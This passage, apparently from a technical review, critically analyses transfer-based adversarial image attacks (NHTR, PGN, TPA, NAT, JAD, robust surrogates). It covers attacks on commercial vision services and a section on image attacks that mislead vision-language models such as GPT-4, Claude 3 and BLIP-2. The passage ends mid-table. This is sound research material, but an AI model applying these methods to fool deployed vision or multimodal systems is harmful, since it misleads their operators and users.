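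The second step replaces H with three values of the loss:

$$v^\top Hv\approx\frac{L(x+hv)+L(x-hv)-2L(x)}{h^2}.$$

At the narrow peak with h = 0.01, this is (4.95 + 4.95 − 10)/0.0001, or −1000.

The actual attack departs from this estimator. Long and colleagues drop the random vectors and use only the direction of the gradient, where they expect high curvature. The result measures curvature along one line, so it is no longer an estimate of the trace, and their claim that the method penalises curvature in all directions does not follow from this term. After rearranging, the attack maximises the average over random neighbours z of

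$$w\,L(z)+\frac{1-w}{2}\big[L(z+hv)+L(z-hv)\big].$$

With their preferred w of 0.3, the neighbour gets 30% of the weight and the points uphill and downhill from it get 35% each.

### Results on transformers and defended targets

Long and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with a budget of 16/255, 10 steps and 20 neighbours per step. Their surrogates were three CNNs and a vision transformer, ViT-B. The targets with standard training were three CNNs (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and Inception-ResNet-v2) and two transformers (Swin-B and DeiT-B). The table averages success rates within each group of targets. "Momentum" is the plain momentum attack.

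| Surrogate | Targets | Momentum | RAP | PGN | NHTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | CNNs | 42.3% | 69.8% | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| Inception-v3 | Transformers | 14.6% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 47.0% |
| Inception-v4 | CNNs | 44.9% | 67.6% | 80.5% | 85.8% |
| Inception-v4 | Transformers | 16.1% | 41.2% | 45.6% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-101 | CNNs | 41.2% | 77.1% | 80.9% | 90.8% |
| ResNet-101 | Transformers | 13.0% | 41.7% | 51.8% | 60.9% |
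| ViT-B | CNNs | 34.4% | 50.8% | 54.3% | 59.3% |
| ViT-B | Transformers | 51.7% | 69.6% | 75.7% | 80.7% |

Across all five targets, NHTR's success rate was 5 to 10 points higher than PGN's and 10 to 16 points higher than RAP's, depending on the surrogate. Its lead over PGN was about as large on transformers as on CNNs. But when the surrogate was a CNN, NHTR still succeeded 30 to 38 points less often on transformers than on CNNs.

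Gains on defended targets were similar where the budget was large. These are the results with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

| Defended target | Budget | RAP | PGN | NHTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three adversarially trained networks, average | 16/255 | 47.1% | 58.9% | 63.9% |
| Randomised smoothing (a vote over noisy copies) | 16/255 | 71.6% | 65.3% | 78.9% |
| NRP | 16/255 | 29.5% | 54.2% | 60.1% |
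| RDC (a diffusion model used as a classifier) | 8/255 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 20.1% |
| DiffPure | 4/255 | 7.6% | 7.1% | 11.3% |

These rates include errors the targets make without any attack. The weakest attack they tried on DiffPure had a 6.2% success rate, so NHTR may have added only about 5 percentage points of error. Zhao and colleagues reported much higher success rates against DiffPure, but with a budget four times as large.

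RAP's figures should be treated with some caution. Its average on the same three adversarially trained networks fell from 47.1% with one surrogate to 22.6% with three (Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and ResNet-101). Attacking the three surrogates together should help an attack transfer, and it did help the other attacks. Long and colleagues do not explain RAP's drop, but it suggests that RAP's settings were poor in at least one of these experiments.

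### Does flatness guarantee transfer?

Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, a NeurIPS paper from 2024, challenged the idea behind these attacks. They studied $D(x)=L_t(x)-L_s(x)$, the difference between the target's and the surrogate's loss, and derived an upper bound on its square at the adversarial image:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[D(x+\delta)^2\big]\;\le\;&\mathbb{E}\big[D(x)^2+C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big]\\&+(1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla L_s(x+\delta)\|^2\big]\\&+2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|^2\sum_i\big|\partial_i^2L_s(x+\delta)\big|\Big].\end{aligned}$$

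The first line measures how much the networks differ on the unaltered image. The second measures how steep the surrogate's loss is at the adversarial image, and the third measures how much the loss curves there. C lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the distribution of natural images.

The bound has several premises:

- the probability density of natural images and its gradient are both bounded;
- an adversarial image is no more probable than the original;
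- the adversarial image has at least as high a loss on the surrogate as on the target;
- the surrogate is a ResNet-like network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs;
- the perturbation is small.

The last premise is doubtful in practice. A perturbation at 16/255 on a 224-by-224 photograph can have a squared length of about 590, which multiplies every term but one.

Fan and colleagues take "flat" to mean that the slope at the adversarial image is small. A small slope does not make the third line small, so they conclude that flatness alone is not enough. They illustrate this with the function sin(x²). Its slope is zero at both x = 0 and x ≈ 1.25, but its second derivative is 2 at the first point and −6.3 at the second.

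This objection is fair against penalising the slope at a single point, but weaker against RAP or NHTR, since a peak that curves sharply is not flat in the sense those attacks use. Even against a single-point penalty, it shows only that a bound may stay high, which need not mean poor transfer. The first line is more basic. It does not depend on where the attacker searches, so no amount of flatness removes the difference between the two networks.

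Fan and colleagues then turn the upper bound into a lower bound on the target's loss. Writing K for the upper bound's right-hand side, they state that $L_t^2\ge|L_s^2-K|$, which does not follow. If the surrogate's loss is 5, the target's is 4 and K is 1, the upper bound holds, but the lower bound would require 16 to be at least 24. The upper bound does imply that the target's average loss is at least the surrogate's average loss minus $\sqrt K$.

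Their attack, TPA, maximises the surrogate's loss minus the average gradient norm at random neighbours. They say it differs fundamentally from attacks that penalise only the gradient at the adversarial image, and they cite PGN as one of these. But PGN also samples random neighbours, and its objective covers the neighbourhood too, so the two attacks are closely related.

In tests by Fan and colleagues on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 surrogate, TPA fooled a ViT on 93.5% of images and a Swin transformer on 91.0%, compared with 62.6% and 60.8% for RAP. Every attack ran for 20 steps, whereas Ge and colleagues had run RAP for 400. The baselines did not include PGN. Fan and colleagues also showed 100 adversarial images to GPT-4 and Claude 3, and a volunteer judged 56 of GPT-4's descriptions and 62 of Claude 3's to be mostly or totally wrong.

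Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, claim a guarantee. (They write of minima because they minimise the attack's failure.) Let $R_t(x')$ be the expected failure of an adversarial image x′ over a distribution of targets, and $\hat R_s(x')$ its average failure on K surrogates. With high probability over the choice of surrogates,

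$$R_t(x')\le\hat R_s(x')+\Big[\max_{\|u\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_s(x'+u)-\hat R_s(x')\Big]+\frac{1}{c_1}D_{st}+c_2r+\kappa.$$

The bracketed term is the sharpness at x′, and $D_{st}$ measures how differently the surrogates and targets respond to adversarial images that fail on the surrogates at a rate of at most r. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ control the trade-off between these terms, and κ accounts for having only K surrogates.

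In practice this guarantees very little. The attacker cannot compute $D_{st}$ without the targets. In the simplest version, which uses total variation distance, $D_{st}$ is the largest gap in failure between surrogates and targets over all such images, so the bound on the gap for one image is true by definition. Meanwhile κ is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{4K}\ln\Big(1+\frac{\gamma^2}{\rho^2}\Big)},$$

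where d is the number of pixel values and γ the budget. Failure is at most 1, so the bound says nothing unless κ is below 1. With ρ equal to γ, that takes over 500 surrogates for CIFAR-10 and over 26,000 for 224-by-224 photographs.

The two theories conflict less than their claims suggest. Zheng and colleagues also say that sharpness alone cannot guarantee transfer, and they criticise RAP, PGN and TPA for ignoring the difference between surrogate and target. Their attack combines RAP with four kinds of surrogate: CNNs and transformer-like networks, each with standard or adversarial training. It computes a separate low neighbour for each surrogate. They report that both flatness and surrogate diversity improved transfer.

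### Curvature, sampling and compute

Most of the measured gains combine the effects of lower curvature and more computation. With Ge and colleagues' settings, the plain momentum attack computes 10 gradients per image and PGN computes 400. RAP computes about 3,400, because 300 of its 400 rounds include ten downhill steps. NHTR computes 600. On 1,000 images, Long and colleagues timed PGN at 689 seconds, NHTR at 813 and RAP at 4,072. RAP was the slowest of the three but also the weakest, so compute alone does not explain the ranking.

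Long and colleagues measured the trace on Inception-v3, where its average size was 12.5 for RAP's images, 9.3 for PGN's and 5.2 for NHTR's, which matches the order in which the attacks transfer. But the three attacks also differ in other ways. The main experiments varied w from 0.1 to 0.9 and included no run at w = 1, where the curvature term vanishes and only the sampling of neighbours remains.

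Ge and colleagues ran a cleaner test by adding a slope penalty, computed at one random neighbour per step, to two simple attacks on Inception-v3. The penalty raised average success on seven other networks by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 points for the momentum attack. In Long and colleagues' tests, PGN beat the momentum attack by much more, 20 to 40 points.

Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, used five neighbours per step for every attack that samples neighbours. Their own attack, PFA, addresses a different problem, which is that the loss may be high at an image and at a neighbour but dip between them. So PFA also maximises the average loss at five points along a straight line that starts at each sampled neighbour and runs in the direction that lowers the loss. The path in the title is this short line, not the route the attack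 takes from the original image.

Leaving out the surrogate itself, the average success rates on the other eight networks are:

| Attack | Inception-v3 surrogate | ResNet-50 surrogate | DenseNet-121 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 33.7% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| GRA | 50.2% | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| TPA | 51.3% | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| PGN | 55.0% | 79.6% | 83.3% |
| PFA | 56.8% | 80.9% | 84.2% |

GRA uses gradients from random neighbours without an explicit flatness penalty, but it achieves 77% of PGN's gain over momentum with the Inception-v3 surrogate and over 90% with the other two surrogates. Most of PGN's gain therefore seems to come from sampling neighbours.

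That does not rule out flatness as the reason, because sampling favours flat regions by itself. If each pixel value of the neighbours varies uniformly by up to ξ, the average loss over them is, to second order,

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[L(x'+u)\big]\approx L(x')+\frac{\xi^2}{6}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The trace is negative at a maximum, so an attack that maximises this average already penalises curvature in every direction. The approximation is crude for neighbourhoods as wide as PGN's. Still, because sampling already penalises curvature, comparing it with and without an extra penalty measures only what the extra penalty adds.

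Averaging gradients over neighbours could also help for a reason unrelated to peaks. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, attribute poor transfer to perturbations that drift away from natural images into regions where networks disagree. At each step, they filter the image, for example by resizing or denoising it, before passing it to the surrogate. Averaging may remove some of the noise that this filtering removes.

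PFA's success rate is 0.9 to 1.8 points higher than PGN's, but PFA computes 300 gradients per image and PGN computes 100. Tao and colleagues varied the weight of the path term from 0 upwards, and success peaked at a weight of 0.1 to 0.2. But any weight above 0 also multiplies the number of gradients by six. In the same experiments, success kept rising with the number of neighbours until about 25 per step, so PGN might have matched PFA if it had also computed 300 gradients per image by using more neighbours.

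## What stronger transfer attacks do to fixed targets

How much a stronger transfer attack lowers accuracy depends on the target as well as the attack. Recent attacks that use a CNN as the surrogate fool most other CNNs but far fewer vision transformers. Adversarially trained targets resist attacks from standard surrogates fairly well, but they are vulnerable to attacks from adversarially trained ones. The tests below leave the target's weights unchanged, so they are relevant to claim (a). They are relevant to estimates of worst-case robustness only if they reveal a weakness that white-box attacks had missed.

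### One CNN against 41 networks

In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) attacked 41 ImageNet networks using one surrogate, the CNN VGG16. The targets range from AlexNet (2012) to RDNet (2024), and all had standard training.

Their attack trains a generator, a separate network that turns any photograph into an adversarial one in a single pass. Earlier generators learned to change the output of one middle layer of the surrogate as much as possible. In VGG16 that layer has 512 channels, each responding to a different kind of pattern. Nakka and Alahi found that LTP, one of these earlier generators, left about 83% of the channels almost unchanged and put much the same circular texture on every photograph. A target that makes little use of circular textures could easily withstand LTP.

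NAT therefore trains a separate generator for each channel. Training 512 generators fully would have taken too much computation, so Nakka and Alahi trained each one briefly, kept the 40 that best fooled another CNN, DenseNet-121, and trained only those on all of ImageNet. The table shows average success on 5,000 photographs at a budget of 10/255.

| Targets | Best earlier generator | NAT, 1 attempt | NAT, 10 attempts | NAT, 40 attempts |
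|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 CNNs | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |
| 7 transformers | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |

DenseNet-121 is also one of the 16 CNN targets, which favours NAT slightly. Without it, the average for one attempt is 83.6% instead of 84.0%.

Success rates varied widely around these averages. Among the hybrids, which mostly combine convolutions with the attention layers of a transformer, NAT fooled MobileViT on 92.1% of photographs and CrossViT on 19.2%. On the two plain vision transformers, NAT did no better than an earlier generator called BIA. Its success rate was 18.0% on ViT-B/16 and 18.1% on ViT-L/16, compared with 19.2% and 18.8% for BIA. The improvement on transformers came from the other five, such as BEiT, where the success rate was 17.1% with BIA and 30.5% with NAT.

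An attack "succeeds" here if it changes the target's label, whether or not the original label was correct. If a transformer classifies 80% of unaltered photographs correctly and 25% of its labels change, its accuracy is still at least 55%. That would be a poor estimate of its worst-case robustness, since white-box attacks by Mahmood and colleagues reduced a large ViT to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a smaller budget.

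In the columns for 10 and 40 attempts, the attacker sends the target several versions of the same photograph, each from a different generator, and succeeds if any of them works. The order is fixed in advance, and no version depends on the target's earlier outputs. The extra attempts help because different generators fail on different photographs. For the seven transformers, the success rate rises from 25.0% to 53.5% with the same surrogate, budget and targets.

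NAT also transferred to networks trained on other data. Nakka and Alahi tested nine classifiers of bird species, aircraft models and car models, none of which had been used to train their generators. Average accuracy was 90.8% on unaltered photographs, 40.9% after one attempt and 18.0% after ten. FACL, the best earlier generator, reduced accuracy to 44.1% after one attempt. However, all nine classifiers belong to the same broad family of CNNs, and FACL did better than NAT on the three ResNet-50s.

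### Why another attack reports over 95% on transformers

*Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher rates for its attack, JAD, which succeeded on 95.3% to 97.2% of ImageNet photographs against three transformers. JAD trains a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on adversarial images made with a VGG-16 and a ViT. Attention maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that each network relies on, guide the training. This is meant to concentrate the perturbation on parts that matter to both networks, so that it fools both kinds of target.

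Both papers tested the transformers DeiT and Swin, but under different conditions and possibly in different sizes. The table also includes two older attacks that Li and colleagues ran for comparison. L2T transforms the image before computing each gradient, and RayS uses only queries.

| Attack | Source of information | Budget | Images sent to the target | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | VGG16 | 10/255 | 1 | 20.5% | 28.8% |
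| NAT | VGG16 | 10/255 | Up to 10 | 38.7% | 53.6% |
| L2T | VGG-16 | 16/255 | 1 | 55.5% | 74.5% |
| JAD, compared with transfer attacks | VGG-16, perhaps also a ViT | 16/255 | Unclear | 76.3% | 88.8% |
| RayS | The target's answers | 16/255 | Up to 1,000 | 73.4% | 93.9% |
| JAD, compared with query attacks | VGG-16, a ViT and the target's answers | 16/255 | Up to 1,000 | 97.2% | 95.3% |

L2T, which uses none of JAD's ideas, already closes well over half of the gap between NAT's single attempt and JAD's transfer result. The larger budget probably accounts for much of this. L2T also works on each photograph separately for many steps, whereas NAT's generator makes one pass.

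JAD also uses information about transformers that an attacker with only a VGG-16 lacks. When Li and colleagues used ViT-B as the surrogate for every attack, JAD's advantage on transformers disappeared. JAD averaged 92.9% on the three transformer targets, while ATT, an attack designed for transfer between vision transformers, averaged 93.7%. On CNN targets, JAD still led with 89.3%, compared with 85.3% for L2T.

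The highest success rates also depend on querying the target. JAD may query it up to 1,000 times per photograph and stops when it succeeds, so its 95% to 97% is not a strict transfer result. JAD needed far fewer queries than RayS, with a median of one and an average of 1 to 17 on the three transformers, compared with an average of more than 400 for RayS. But RayS eventually fooled Swin on 93.9% of photographs without any surrogate, so the high success rate is not new.

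JAD may not have kept to the same budget as the other attacks. It changes a compressed representation of the image and then decodes the result into pixels. The published algorithm limits the change in the representation to 16/255 but does not limit the change in the decoded image. A small change to the representation can produce a larger change in the pixels, and compressing and decoding a photograph alters it slightly even without an attack.

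Li and colleagues also seem to have measured part of the transfer comparison on only 38 photographs, because JAD's six success rates with a ResNet-50 surrogate are all whole multiples of 1/38. Five of the six results for another attack, SIA, are the same with the ResNet-50 surrogate as with a VGG-16 surrogate, so one set is probably a copying error. The results still support claim (a), because standard transformers lose a lot of accuracy to L2T and several other attacks at 16/255, even when the attacker has only a CNN. But they are weak evidence that JAD's attention maps are responsible for its lead.

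### Robust surrogates against robust targets

Adversarially trained targets are harder to fool if the attacker has a standard surrogate. Awad and colleagues tested surrogates that were adversarially trained too. They adversarially trained 36 CNN and vision transformer architectures, and took standard versions of the same architectures from a public collection.

Testing every pair would have taken too long, so they chose eight surrogates and 16 targets. The surrogates were standard and adversarially trained versions of four small networks: DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny. The targets were standard and adversarially trained versions of eight larger networks, including ResNet-152, EfficientNet-B7 and ViT-B/16. They used each surrogate to make adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two per class, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, uses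 momentum and averages the surrogate's gradients over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness.

The table shows the targets' average accuracy. Each attack figure covers 32 pairs of networks.

| | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

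Attacks made with adversarially trained surrogates were stronger against both kinds of target. Against adversarially trained targets, they left lower accuracy than attacks made with the standard version of the same surrogate in all 32 comparisons, and by a wide margin. Against standard targets, they did so in 27 of 32. In most of the exceptions, the surrogate and target were closely related, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, where the standard surrogate's attacks left 8.5% accuracy and the adversarially trained one's left 12.0%.

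When the target was a standard network, the surrogate's architecture mattered about as much as its training. Attacks from the standard EfficientNet-B0 left these targets with 22.8% accuracy on average. Only its adversarially trained version lowered accuracy further, to 19.7%, and the other three adversarially trained networks were weaker surrogates.

Awad and colleagues describe the 13.2% as the most striking result and conclude that robust networks are especially good at attacking one another. Whether this holds depends on whether the damage is measured in percentage points or relative to starting accuracy. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by almost the same amount in both groups, 51.2 percentage points for adversarially trained targets and 51.7 for standard ones. The adversarially trained targets ended up lower because they started lower. But they lost a larger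 share of the images they had classified correctly, about 80% compared with 66%.

The effect on adversarially trained targets is large by either measure compared with that of attacks from standard surrogates, which lowered their results by only 16.2 points. This agrees with older CIFAR-10 results from Mądry and colleagues, and with the finding that attacks transfer well from surrogates trained with a small adversarial budget.

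### Do robust networks share features?

Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same features, so that an attack on those features works on all of them. They used integrated gradients, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's prediction. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and patches of background.

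This explanation is reasonable, but a few example photographs can't establish it. Testing whether the effect holds between different architectures is more informative, so the next table uses only the adversarially trained targets and splits the results by type of network.

| Surrogate and target | Accuracy, standard surrogate | Accuracy, adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CNN to CNN | 46.7% | 9.0% |
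| ViT to ViT | 48.3% | 6.9% |
| CNN to ViT | 54.9% | 19.3% |
| ViT to CNN | 49.4% | 23.8% |

Adversarially trained surrogates do much better in every row, so they share something with the targets that carries over between architectures. But target accuracy is two to three times as high when the surrogate and target come from different families. If adversarial training gave all networks the same features, this difference should be small. The ViT-to-ViT row contains only one pair, for which the paper's text gives 11.95% but its full results give 6.9%.

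The standard and adversarially trained networks also differ in ways other than adversarial training. Awad and colleagues trained all the robust networks themselves, using the same attack and nearly the same settings within each family, but they used ready-made standard networks with different training histories. Networks trained in such similar ways may make similar mistakes for that reason alone. This could exaggerate how well attacks transfer between adversarially trained networks, but it does not explain why adversarially trained surrogates also do better against the ready-made standard targets.

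Low input curvature could also contribute, since adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother. Awad and colleagues measured neither curvature nor gradient alignment, so their results can't distinguish the effect of a smoother surrogate from the effect of sharing more features with the targets.

### Whether 13% reveals a new weakness

A network's accuracy might fall from 64% on clean inputs to 13% under a transfer attack. Whether this reveals a serious hidden flaw depends on the network's accuracy under a white-box attack with the same budget.

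Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks on perturbations of only up to 2/255. They used free adversarial training, which reduces compute by using each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights. Their transfer attack allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, eight times the training limit.

The paper reports white-box results up to 5/255. Awad and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps on all 50,000 validation photographs, and these are the averages for the eight adversarially trained targets:

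| Budget of the white-box attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 65.1% |
| 1/255 | 50.6% |
| 2/255 | 36.4% |
| 3/255 | 24.6% |
| 4/255 | 16.0% |
| 5/255 | 10.1% |

The white-box attack had already reduced accuracy on these photographs to 10.1% at 5/255. Any image within 5/255 of the original is also within 16/255, so worst-case robust accuracy at 16/255 can be at most 10.1%. The transfer attack left an average of 13.2% with more than three times the budget, so this result is not evidence of a new weakness.

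(The two attacks used different samples of photographs, but this makes little difference. Clean accuracy was 65.1% on the larger sample and 64.3% on the smaller.)

The paper does not report white-box accuracy at 16/255, but that accuracy is probably close to zero. Each of the last two budget increases removed more than a third of the remaining accuracy. If each further increase of 1/255 removed just a third, average accuracy would be about 0.1% at 16/255.

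The best individual surrogates improve slightly on the published upper bound. For each of the eight targets, at least one adversarially trained surrogate reduced accuracy further than PGD had at 5/255. With the best surrogate for each target, accuracy averages 7.1%, about three points below the white-box figure. But the transfer attack had a much larger budget, so this is no sign of gradient masking.

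The transfer results still matter to a company that keeps its network secret. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 and an adversarially trained surrogate would leave a standard target with 26.6% accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 13.2%. At this budget, the company would be better off with standard training, provided that its attackers use no queries and don't obtain the weights. Adversarial training might well be the better choice at budgets nearer to 2/255, where it is supposed to help, but Awad and colleagues ran the transfer benchmark only at 16/255.

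They also warn that widespread adversarial training could create many dangerous surrogates. Publishing robust networks saves attackers some work, but attackers can also train their own. The four surrogates in this study have only 3.5 to 8.1 million parameters, yet they fooled targets with up to 119 million. A company that avoids adversarial training therefore does little to protect anyone else from this attack.

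### Commercial vision services

Researchers usually know which photographs a target was trained on and exactly which labels it can give, but attackers of a commercial service know neither. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters by sending adversarial images to the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. It combined nine attacks with different surrogates and training methods to make 180 settings, and applied each to the same 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

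A service may return a long list of labels, each with a confidence score, and its labels don't match ImageNet's. For a photograph of a baseball, it might return "sports", "sphere" and "baseball". Mao and colleagues decided by hand which labels were acceptable for each class. They counted an attack as successful if no acceptable label had a confidence above a threshold of 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two.

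The middle column of the table gives the average success rate across all settings that used a ResNet surrogate. The right-hand column comes from a separate experiment with random patterns.

| Service | Average transfer attack | Random patterns that fooled a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

These averages describe an attacker who picks a setting at random, so a skilled attacker would do better. They can also include photographs that a service would have got wrong without any attack. Mao and colleagues warn against using the averages to rank the services, because the results depend on the ten classes, the hand-made lists of labels and the thresholds.

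More surprisingly, the random patterns in the right-hand column succeeded on every service more often than the average attack, even though Mao and colleagues used no gradients to make them. They changed every pixel value by 0.1, about 25/255, and kept only the patterns that fooled a surrogate.

The size of the change probably explains part of this. Mao and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between the success rate and the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length, compared with at most 0.41 for its $\ell_\infty$ size. A pattern that changes every pixel value by the full amount an $\ell_\infty$ budget allows has the greatest $\ell_2$ length possible under that budget. The scoring may also have raised the success rate, since a noisy image counts as a success even if it only lowers the service's confidence in the correct label below the threshold.

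Mao and colleagues suggest that the one-step attack FGSM beat PGD by 7.0 percentage points because PGD fits the surrogate too closely. Perturbation length could also explain the gap, since FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget, while PGD can leave many of them closer to the original. Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, such as DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, did worst.

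The surrogate's training made little difference to the success rate. The target service accounted for 64.5% of the variation in success rates, and the choice of attack accounted for about another 24 points. The surrogate's pre-training and training data added about one point, and its depth added nothing measurable. Adversarially trained surrogates raised the success rate by an average of 1.0 percentage point. In a second experiment, on classifying faces by gender, they lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1 points.

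This seems to contradict the large advantage that Awad and colleagues found for adversarially trained surrogates, but the two studies trained those surrogates very differently. Awad and colleagues trained whole networks on ImageNet. Mao and colleagues used about 5,000 photographs for object recognition, and for half of the surrogates they retrained only the last layer of an existing network. Adversarial training can hardly change a network's features if the earlier layers stay fixed.

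Some later attacks succeeded much more often. At 16/255, the attacks by Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's service succeeded on more than half of the images, even with a standard surrogate. The two studies used different photographs, attacks and scoring methods, and Alibaba may have changed its service in between. The low average of 6.4% in 2022 therefore did not guarantee safety, even against attackers who made no queries.

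Mao and colleagues also counted how often a service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. This happened for 2.9% to 10.0% of images, depending on the service. They take this as evidence against an earlier claim that targeted attacks almost never transfer. The evidence is limited because an image counts even if the service also returned the correct label, and because some wrong labels are closely related to the correct one.

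### Models that combine images and text

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and answers in text. It usually has a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into a list of numbers, and a language model that uses those numbers to write the answer. An attacker can therefore affect the answer by changing only the image.

Such an attack is harder to score than an attack on a classifier, because a description can change without becoming wrong. An attack that only has to alter the model's answer may therefore appear more successful than it is. A targeted attack that has to produce one exact sentence is a stricter test.

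Fan and colleagues tested attacks made on ordinary image classifiers against GPT-4 (2023) and Claude 3 (2024). The attacks misled both models more than half the time, by one volunteer's count.

Other attacks work well on the model used to make them and poorly on other models. CroPA, from 2024, alters an image so that a vision-language model gives the attacker's answer whatever the prompt. What its inventors call "cross-prompt transferability" differs from transfer between classifiers, because the attacker has the gradients of the model under attack. In *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), Mittal, Pandey and colleagues repeated the original experiments and confirmed that the attack transferred between prompts better than the methods it was compared with. They also confirmed that it transferred poorly between models, a limitation its inventors had acknowledged.

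The likely reason is that CroPA computes its changes on a single model. Mittal and colleagues found that targeted attacks transferred much better between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar vision encoders, than between models with different ones. They also tried the Context Injection Attack, another method meant to work across prompts, and found negligible transfer between models. Attacks on classifiers also usually transfer best between closely related architectures.

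Models also differ in how they use the image. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP combine it with the text early, so it influences the whole answer. Mittal and colleagues report that in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, the image enters later and its influence fades as the answer gets longer. They therefore consider targeted success rates a poor basis for comparing different designs, and measure transfer between models by untargeted success. This makes the comparison fairer, but attacks succeed more easily because almost any wrong answer counts.

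To improve transfer between models, Mittal and colleagues changed the attack to act directly on the vision encoder, with a budget of 16/255. They expected this to help only with models that have the same or similar encoders. If so, the encoder would matter more to an attacker than the rest of the model, and a company that builds on a public encoder would be easier to attack than one that trains its own.

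The models in these experiments are old for late 2026. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo all date from 2023. The failures on those models and the successes on GPT-4 and Claude 3 are not good evidence of how current multimodal systems would respond to the same attacks.

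## Lowering curvature in the target model

Attacks usually transfer better from a surrogate with low input curvature, but claim (c) is also about how low curvature affects a target. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, lowered a target's curvature and found that it resisted white-box attacks much better. Zimmer and Karame argue that a target with high curvature resists transfer attacks better. Both can be right, because a target can have adversarial images very close to the original that an attacker using a surrogate fails to find.

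### How curvature limits the distance to an error

The argument that low curvature protects a network is about the length of the smallest perturbation that fools it. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at the image, ν the loss's input curvature there, and c the loss gap, which is how much the loss must rise before the network makes an error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treat the loss near the image as quadratic and derive a lower bound on the length r of any perturbation that causes an error.

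1. The slope raises the loss by at most $\|g\|r$.
2. Curvature adds at most $\tfrac12\nu r^2$.
3. The network errs only if the total reaches c, so r must be at least the positive solution of $\|g\|r+\tfrac12\nu r^2=c$.

Solving the equation gives the first bound below, and a standard inequality for square roots gives the second, simpler one:

$$r\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\|g\|}-\frac{2\nu c^2}{\|g\|^3}.$$

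Suppose the loss gap is 1 and the gradient norm is 2. Cutting the curvature from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the simple bound by 27%, from 0.375 to 0.475. But the exact bound rises by only 5%, from 0.472 to 0.494, so most of the apparent gain comes from the simplification.

| Input curvature | Exact bound | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.494 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.472 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0 |
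| 10 | 0.290 | below 0 |
| 100 | 0.123 | below 0 |

Curvature therefore matters a great deal when it is large relative to the slope, and very little otherwise.

The distance also has an upper bound, because the attacker can always move in the direction in which the loss curves most. This bound has the same form as the exact bound, with $\|g\|$ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that direction. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, this cosine averaged 0.43 for a network with standard training and 0.90 after the researchers fine-tuned it on adversarial images. In the example, at a curvature of 0.5, the distance is between 0.47 and 0.92 if the cosine is 0.43, and between 0.47 and 0.52 if it is 0.90.

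Both bounds hold only if the loss is quadratic, and they can be badly wrong if it isn't. For example, a two-class network might give the correct label a probability of 90%, with the difference between its two scores changing linearly, by 4 per unit of distance, up to the decision boundary. The difference starts at 2.2, so the nearest error is 0.55 away. But the loss has a gradient of 0.4 and a curvature of 1.44, so the exact bound wrongly rules out any error closer than 0.67.

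Multiplying both scores by 3 changes no image's label, so the nearest error is still 0.55 away. But the network becomes more confident, and the curvature of its loss drops from 1.44 to 0.20. The "guaranteed" distance rises to 2.57, which is farther than the nearest error. A measured fall in curvature is therefore not enough to show that a network has become more robust, and researchers also have to attack it.

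### Training the target for low curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues began by looking at what adversarial training does to curvature. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on adversarial images for 20 epochs and computed the eigenvalues of its input Hessian at 100 test images. The large eigenvalues fell sharply. They also attacked the network before and after, with a budget of 4/255:

| Attack | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
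|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
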